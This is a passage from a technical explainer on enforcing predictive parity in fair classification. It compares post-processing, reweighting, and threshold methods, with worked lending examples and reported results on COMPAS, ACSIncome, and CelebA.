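Turning the chosen rates into decisions may require more randomness. Suppose a cut-off gives a group a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, but the program sets targets of 0.70 and 0.25. One of the paper's two procedures ignores the score for a random quarter of the group and approves those people with probability 0.4. The true positive rate becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70, and the false positive rate becomes 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25. This deliberately makes the group's predictions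 worse, a practice that Noriega-Campero and colleagues criticized. The method changes as few decisions as possible to reach the targets.

The method has the same limits as Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, so the reduction with a fixed precision level could in principle find a more accurate classifier by retraining.

### Four criteria at once

Jiang and Dobriban tested the method with limits of 0.05 on four gaps: selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision. They used 5,278 people from COMPAS in two racial groups, and about 1.66 million people from ACSIncome, an American census data set on whether a person earns more than $50,000, in five. The original model was a small neural network. These are averages over 50 random splits of the data, and each gap is the largest between any two groups:

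| Data and constraints | Accuracy | Selection rate gap | TPR gap | FPR gap | Precision gap | False omission gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity only | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| COMPAS, all four (Jiang and Dobriban) | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS, all four (Celis and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
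| ACSIncome, none | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| ACSIncome, demographic parity only | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| ACSIncome, all four (Jiang and Dobriban) | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Enforcing demographic parity alone, with a different post-processing method, lowered accuracy by only one percentage point but widened the precision gap between groups from 0.07 to 0.15 on COMPAS and from 0.23 to 0.35 on ACSIncome. An organisation that used the 2018 algorithm for demographic parity and never measured precision could easily widen the gap in the same way without noticing.

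Most of the accuracy loss appears only when predictive parity is added to the other criteria. On COMPAS, the classifier with demographic parity alone already had small gaps in both error rates, at 67% accuracy. Adding the limit on precision lowered accuracy by another six points. The precision gap ended at 0.07, the same as with no constraints, so the added limit only reversed the increase that the other three criteria had caused.

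The final precision gap is 0.07 on both data sets, above the limit of 0.05. Jiang and Dobriban count the limit as satisfied because the gap is within two standard deviations of it. That is generous, but some overshoot is normal, since the method enforces the limits on one part of the data and measures the gaps on another.

Even if post-processing were allowed to see the test labels, the best rates it could reach would give an accuracy of only 62% on COMPAS and 69% on ACSIncome, so a better search would hardly help. The loss in accuracy comes from the combination of criteria and the quality of the original scores.

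Celis and colleagues' method looks nearly as fair on COMPAS, but its 50% accuracy is no better than random guessing. Its gap in selection rates averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.17, which suggests it usually gave everyone the same prediction and was occasionally very unfair.

When Jiang and Dobriban divided ACSIncome into two groups by gender instead of five by race, accuracy fell less, from 79% to 75% under all four limits. The five-group problem became much harder when they replaced the limits on selection rates and false positive rates with one on false omission rates. Even with the tolerance raised to 0.10, accuracy dropped from 78% to 57%, and the gap in selection rates doubled to 0.48. In two thirds of those runs no solution met the limits, and the method loosened them automatically, by about 4% on average across all runs.

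The search took up to an hour on the largest data set, which is acceptable for a model that an organisation trains once and then uses for months. The experiments set the minimum selection rate at one in ten million, which prevents division by zero but still allows precision to be calculated from only a handful of people.

### Methods that do not search

Trying every precision level is a one-dimensional search, even with fifty groups, because all groups share one level. It therefore avoids the problem that Narasimhan and colleagues criticize in an earlier method for ratio constraints, which solves a number of linear problems that grows exponentially with the number of rates. But a hundred training runs are still a lot for a large neural network.

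The paper's own three-player game trains the model once. For predictive parity between two groups, it needs only four variables to stand in for the model's rates, so the non-convex part of the problem involves those four variables instead of every model parameter. Penalties increase when the variables drift from the actual rates or when the ratios they form are too far apart. The first of the paper's two algorithms for ratios takes gradient steps on these variables directly. The second rewrites the problem so that it is convex in each of two sets of variables when the other is held fixed.

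The convergence theorem of Narasimhan and colleagues does not cover predictive parity. Where it applies, the error after $T$ steps with a perfect learner shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, provided some mixture satisfies the constraints with some slack. Narasimhan and colleagues report that their algorithms beat existing baselines on real fairness data, but a user who gets a poor result cannot tell whether a better classifier exists. With a grid of fixed precision levels, the user can tell, up to the spacing of the grid and the quality of the learner.

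Another option is to reweight the training examples, as *OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) does. The user specifies the groups, the fairness measure and the largest permitted gap. OmniFair converts this constraint into example weights, as the reduction does, and works with any learner that accepts such weights. It tunes one multiplier λ per constraint instead of playing a game, and returns one classifier instead of a mixture.

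Zhang and colleagues list support for predictive parity as an advantage over the 2018 algorithm. However, the weights for it depend on the classifier being trained, and an ordinary learner needs them as constants. They can be calculated from a previous classifier, but if that classifier approved very few people, each false positive gets a large weight, so the next classifier may approve even fewer. Fixing t removes this feedback because the weights no longer depend on how many people the previous classifier approved.

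Tuning is fast because of a monotonicity result: as λ increases, the disparity it penalizes can only fall or stay the same, and so can accuracy. The reason is simple. Let F be the disparity, and suppose h minimizes err + λF while h′ minimizes err + λ′F for a larger λ′. Then

$$\mathrm{err}(h)+\lambda F(h)\le\mathrm{err}(h')+\lambda F(h'),\qquad \mathrm{err}(h')+\lambda'F(h')\le\mathrm{err}(h)+\lambda'F(h).$$

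Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the error terms leaves (λ′ − λ)(F(h′) − F(h)) ≤ 0, so F(h′) cannot be larger than F(h). This argument also works for precision, but only if the learner actually minimizes the objective that includes the true precision gap. Using weights from an earlier classifier changes the objective, so the disparity may increase as λ rises.

Even with a perfect learner, adjusting λ can fail to bring the precision gap close to zero. With f₃ and f₄ from the earlier example, the gap jumps from +0.25 to −0.25 as λ passes 20. The disparity falls, consistent with the theorem, but only a mixture would bring it near zero. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under conditions they call mild, if some classifier satisfies all the constraints, then some choice of multipliers yields one that does. The conditions matter, since the first lender's h₂ satisfies demographic parity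 exactly and no multiplier selects it.

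## What the most accurate classifier under predictive parity looks like

Searching over precision levels finds the most accurate classifier at each level t. Under predictive parity, this classifier may reject the best applicants in a group while approving the worst. It is therefore not always a group-wise threshold rule, which selects everyone in a group whose probability of a positive label exceeds that group's cut-off. The most accurate classifier under demographic parity does take that form.

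### The score behind each decision

Let η be a person's probability of a positive label, given their features and group. Selecting them is a mistake with probability 1 − η and rejecting them is a mistake with probability η, so selecting them saves 2η − 1 mistakes on average. It also adds η − t to the group's surplus of correct selections over the level t. If each unit of surplus in group a earns a reward of $\lambda_a$ (this is $-\delta_a$ in the earlier cost formula for a fixed precision level), the total benefit of selecting the person is

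$$(2\eta-1)+\lambda_a(\eta-t)=(2+\lambda_a)\,\eta-(1+\lambda_at).$$

The best classifier selects people for whom this score is positive. If $\lambda_a$ is above −2, the score rises with η, so the classifier uses an ordinary threshold and selects people whose η is above $(1+\lambda_at)/(2+\lambda_a)$. If $\lambda_a$ is below −2, the score falls as η rises, so the classifier selects people whose η is below the cut-off given by the same formula.

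Such a negative $\lambda_a$ can be necessary when a group's precision is too high. Lowering the cut-off reduces precision only until the classifier selects the whole group, at which point precision equals the base rate. To reduce precision further, the classifier has to reject some applicants, and rejecting the strongest ones reduces it fastest.

Take a group of 400 loan applicants in four equal parts, with repayment chances of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The base rate is 0.8375. Approving the best one, two or three quarters gives a precision of 0.95, 0.925 or 0.883, so no threshold rule gets down to t = 0.8. With $\lambda_a=-7$, the score is 4.6 − 5η:

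| Chance of repaying | Applicants | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | −0.15 | Reject |
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.10 | Approve |
| 0.80 | 100 | 0.60 | Approve |
| 0.70 | 100 | 1.10 | Approve |

The three approved quarters average exactly 0.8. No larger selection averages 0.8, because it takes one and a half applicants from the bottom quarter to offset each applicant from the top quarter, but only one to offset each applicant from the 0.9 quarter. Accuracy here depends only on the number of approvals, since at a precision of 0.8 each approval prevents 0.6 mistakes on average, whoever receives it.

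A weaker second group can give a lender a reason to want a precision of 0.8 in this group. Suppose the other 200 applicants are group B from the earlier example of the lender that sorts people into bands, where nobody has more than a 0.8 chance of repaying. Unless the lender rejects all of group B, the precision the two groups share cannot exceed 0.8. The most accurate fair classifier then approves the 50 best applicants in group B and rejects the best 100 of the 400 in the strong group. On average, it makes 215 wrong decisions out of 600, compared with 115 without the constraint, and 90 of the extra 100 come from rejecting those 100 strong applicants.

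In the reduction, this reversal would show up in the training data, where every label in the strong group would be backwards at $\lambda_a=-7$. Good borrowers would get the label 0, with weight 0.4, and future defaulters would get the label 1, with weight 4.6.

### Why other criteria do not cause this

Under demographic parity, a lender that approves someone with a 0.7 chance of repaying and rejects someone from the same group with a 0.95 chance can swap the two decisions. The selection rate stays the same and the expected number of mistakes falls by 0.5, so the original rule was not optimal. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) uses this kind of argument to show that threshold rules are optimal under demographic parity and under equal false positive rates. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024)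 proves the same result for a broader class of criteria.

Under predictive parity, the same swap raises the group's precision above t and breaks the constraint.

### When threshold rules are optimal

Zeng and colleagues found a condition that rules the problem out. They charge c for a false positive and 1 − c for a false negative, so without a fairness constraint the best classifier selects everyone with η above c. The condition is

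$$\min_a\Pr[Y=1\mid\eta\ge c,\,A=a]\ \ge\ \max_a\Pr[Y=1\mid A=a].$$

The left side is the unconstrained classifier's lowest precision across groups, and the right side is the highest base rate across groups. If the inequality holds, every optimal classifier under predictive parity is a group-wise threshold rule, possibly with random decisions for people exactly at the cut-off.

The proof starts with a fair classifier that is not a threshold rule and builds a better threshold rule from it. If the original classifier's precision is above c and above every base rate, a threshold rule can match that precision in each group while selecting more people, which lowers the total cost. If its precision is below some group's base rate, no threshold rule can match it in that group, so the proof raises the common precision to the highest base rate. The condition guarantees that every group's new cut-off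 is still at or below c, so raising the precision only drops people whom the unconstrained classifier would also reject.

The condition always holds when no group's base rate exceeds c. Zeng and colleagues therefore expect it to hold in lending, where a default costs much more than a missed good loan, and in hiring, where few applicants succeed. It also holds for the lender with bands, whose two groups had unconstrained precisions of 0.90 and 0.70 and base rates of 0.55 and 0.45. It fails when the four-quarter group replaces that lender's group A, because the other group's precision of 0.70 is below the four-quarter group's base rate of 0.8375.

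A second theorem gives a case in which no threshold rule is optimal. Suppose the unconstrained classifier's precision in a large group is lower than a small group's base rate. Any fair threshold rule must then raise the large group's cut-off well above c. If a share v of the large group has η at least u above c but below the new cut-off, rejecting them raises the average loss in that group by at least uv. A classifier can instead keep the large group's cut-off at c and lower the small group's precision by selecting its members with the lowest η. When the large group makes up more than 2/(2 + uv) of the population, this alternative always has a lower loss.

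With u = 0.1 and v = 0.2, that bound requires the large group to make up more than 99% of the population. But reversals also happen in much more balanced populations. In the four-quarter example, the strong group is the majority, with two thirds of the applicants.

### Upper and lower thresholds

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, give a fuller description. They assume large groups with some people at every value of η, and a precision level at which selecting people is worthwhile. The best rule in each group then depends on its base rate:

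- If t is above the base rate, the rule selects everyone above a cut-off.
- If t is below the base rate, it selects everyone below a cut-off.

The reason is the same as in the four-quarter example. At a fixed precision t, the decision-maker wants to select as many people as possible. The average η of the n people with the lowest η in a group rises with n until it reaches the base rate. So when t is below the base rate, the largest selection consists of the people with the lowest η, added until their average is exactly t. If the number of people selected is fixed in advance, every selection with precision t is equally good.

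Baumann and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulated bank that earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. Without a fairness constraint, the bank would lend to anyone with more than a 0.3 chance of repaying. The base rate is 0.39 in one group and 0.60 in the other.

| | Groups of equal size | Stronger group a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | Approve above 0.44 | Approve above 0.37 |
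| Stronger group | Approve above 0.08 | Approve below 0.84 |
| Common precision | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Only the group sizes differ between the two columns. When the stronger group is small, the bank rejects the 12% or so of it most likely to repay. This lets it approve about 12% more of the weaker group, which is ten times as large. Each rejected applicant would have earned the bank about 6 on average, but for each one it rejects, it can approve about ten others who earn it about 1 each.

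This example also shows that the condition of Zeng and colleagues is stricter than necessary. It fails in both columns because the weaker group's unconstrained precision, 0.51, is below the stronger group's base rate, 0.60. Yet ordinary thresholds are optimal in the first column. The condition does not depend on group sizes, which determine whether ordinary thresholds are optimal in this example.

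On the COMPAS data, where a positive prediction means detention, Baumann and colleagues gave a missed reoffender ten times the weight of a wrongful detention. The best rule under predictive parity detained white defendants with a predicted risk above 0.27 and non-white defendants with a predicted risk above 0.05. Precision was 0.49 in both groups. This matches the non-white group's base rate to two decimals, so the rule was already detaining nearly everyone in that group. They note that if the group had been much smaller, the best rule would have reversed and released its highest-risk defendants.

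### A threshold on a different score

Celis and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier within fixed precision limits is an "instance-dependent threshold function". This is consistent with the results above because their threshold applies to a corrected score, which combines η with the penalties for violating the constraints, rather than to η alone.

If the classifier uses group membership and both precision limits equal t, their score becomes

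$$\eta-\tfrac12+\kappa_a(\eta-t),$$

where $\kappa_a$ is the multiplier for the lower limit minus the one for the upper limit. Doubling it gives $(2+\lambda_a)\eta-(1+\lambda_at)$, with $\lambda_a=2\kappa_a$. The classifier always selects people whose corrected score is above zero, but when $\lambda_a$ is below −2 those are the people with low η. So both results are correct, and only the theorem of Zeng and colleagues is about cut-offs on η itself.

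(The theorem of Celis and colleagues does pass over ties. When many people share a score of exactly zero, as in the lender's bands, meeting the constraint may require approving a random fraction of them.)

If the classifier cannot use group membership, even the direction of the rule can vary within a group. The correction depends on the probability that a person belongs to each group given their features, so two people with the same η can get opposite decisions.

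### FairBayes-DPP

Zeng and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm called FairBayes-DPP, which adjusts the cut-offs of a trained model:

1. It trains a model with an ordinary loss to estimate η for every person, using their group as an input.
2. It measures each group's precision at the cut-off c. If the lowest is below the highest base rate, it stops and recommends considering another fairness criterion.
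3. Otherwise it tries a grid of cut-offs for one group, starting where that group's precision reaches the highest base rate. For each, it finds the cut-offs that give the other groups the same precision.
4. It keeps the combination with the lowest cost on the data.

A group's precision never falls as its cut-off rises, so the algorithm can find the matching cut-offs quickly by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the right value. Precision measured on a sample can fluctuate slightly, but Zeng and colleagues say this causes no problems. The method requires no retraining and works with any number of groups.

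The check in step 2 uses estimates, so the result can depend on chance in a close case. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing some slack or using a formal statistical test. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm will also sometimes refuse when threshold rules are optimal, as it would for the simulated bank with equal groups.

### How well it worked

In a simulation with a known optimum, one group had a base rate of 0.2 and the other's varied from 0.2 to 0.6. At 0.6, the unconstrained classifier had an accuracy of 78.1% and a precision gap of 0.113. FairBayes-DPP reduced the gap to 0.038 with an accuracy of 77.8%, the same as the theoretical optimum under predictive parity. Much of the remaining gap was probably noise from the test sets of 5,000 people, since both classifiers still showed gaps of nearly 0.05 when the base rates were equal and there was no true gap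 to remove. The theorem's condition would have failed at a base rate of about 0.613, so the simulation came close to that limit but did not test beyond it.

On the Adult income data and COMPAS, Zeng and colleagues report smaller gaps with the constraint than without it, at almost the same accuracy. Their p-values for the reductions, 0.0004 and 0.00000003, reflect how consistent the reductions were over 100 repetitions and are a poor guide to how large they were. The researchers also drew the training, validation and test sets with replacement, at 70%, 50% and 30% of the data. Those shares add up to 150%, so some people almost certainly appeared in more than one set, which may have made both classifiers look better than they are.

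The largest test used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces. The task was to predict attributes such as hair colour from the image with equal precision for men and women. Of the 27 attributes with enough data, "Young" violated the condition, which left 26. A selection of the results:

| Attribute | Precision gap before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.169 → 0.075 | 0.826 → 0.825 |
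| Blond hair | 0.119 → 0.028 | 0.959 → 0.958 |
| Big lips | 0.115 → 0.023 | 0.717 → 0.706 |
| Wearing earrings | 0.207 → 0.075 | 0.908 → 0.889 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.063 → 0.110 | 0.875 → 0.873 |
| Straight hair | 0.020 → 0.056 | 0.842 → 0.842 |

The average gap over all 26 attributes fell from 0.083 to 0.041, and only big lips and earrings lost more than half a percentage point of accuracy. The gap grew for five attributes, all of which had started below 0.07. Cut-offs that equalize precision on the validation images do not equalize it exactly on new ones, so the adjustment can widen a gap that was small to begin with.

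These experiments compared FairBayes-DPP only with unconstrained training, so they do not show whether it beats other ways of enforcing predictive parity. FairBayes-DPP also depends on good estimates of η in every group, and in further simulations it became unstable when one group was very small.

### A flawed criterion or a missing condition

Baumann and colleagues call a rule fair within a group if everyone it selects from the group has an η at least as high as everyone it rejects. A reversed threshold violates this as badly as possible, because everyone it selects has a lower η than everyone it rejects. In lending, it denies loans to the most creditworthy members of the group.

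Zeng and colleagues see this as evidence of a limitation in predictive parity itself, so their algorithm recommends another criterion when the condition fails. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) also questions whether such constraints are appropriate when they leave some subgroups much worse off. Other criteria can permit unfairness within a group too. Demographic parity, for example, allows a lender to select at random from one group. But a lender that maximizes accuracy under demographic parity has no reason to do this, whereas maximizing accuracy under predictive parity can itself lead to the unfair rule.

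Another response is to keep predictive parity and also require fairness within groups, which is easy to add to a search over precision levels. A reversed rule always has a precision at or below the group's base rate, so the search can exclude such rules by considering only precision levels above the highest base rate (and above one half, if both kinds of mistake are weighted equally). FairBayes-DPP limits its search in a similar way.

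When the stronger group is small, predictive parity alone lowers the simulated bank's expected profit by about 7%. Adding the condition that rules out the reversed threshold raises the loss to about 10%. The weaker group bears much of the burden, because its cut-off goes back up from 0.37 to 0.44.

Another repair is to require equal false omission rates as well as equal precision, which takes the rejected people into account too. This prevents reversals as long as selected people are more likely than rejected people to have a positive label. Each group's base rate is a weighted average of its precision and its false omission rate, so the common precision must then be above every base rate. But Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule meeting both requirements is unfair within every group except one.

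Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, show how this unfairness can arise. Their exact method for scores that take finitely many values may mix a threshold rule with a coin toss that ignores the score. Suppose a threshold rule selects half of a group with a base rate of 0.55, with a precision of 0.90 and a false omission rate of 0.20. If a fair coin decides for a random quarter of the group instead, precision falls to 0.81 and the false omission rate rises to 0.29. This change may be needed to match another group's rates, but one in eight applicants in the top-scoring half are then rejected by chance. In some data there is no solution. Jiang and Dobriban, who also limited other gaps, often found none at a tolerance of 0.05.

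The within-group condition can also leave no classifier to choose from. In the four-quarter example it requires a precision of at least 0.8375, and nobody in group B has more than a 0.8 chance of repaying. The case for blaming predictive parity is strongest here, although much of the harm comes from requiring exact equality. If the lender approves everyone in the strong group and the best 50 applicants in group B, precision is 0.8375 in the strong group and 0.80 in group B, and the lender makes 125 wrong decisions. Closing the remaining gap of 3.75 percentage points means rejecting the 100 applicants most likely to repay, which raises the number of wrong decisions to 215.
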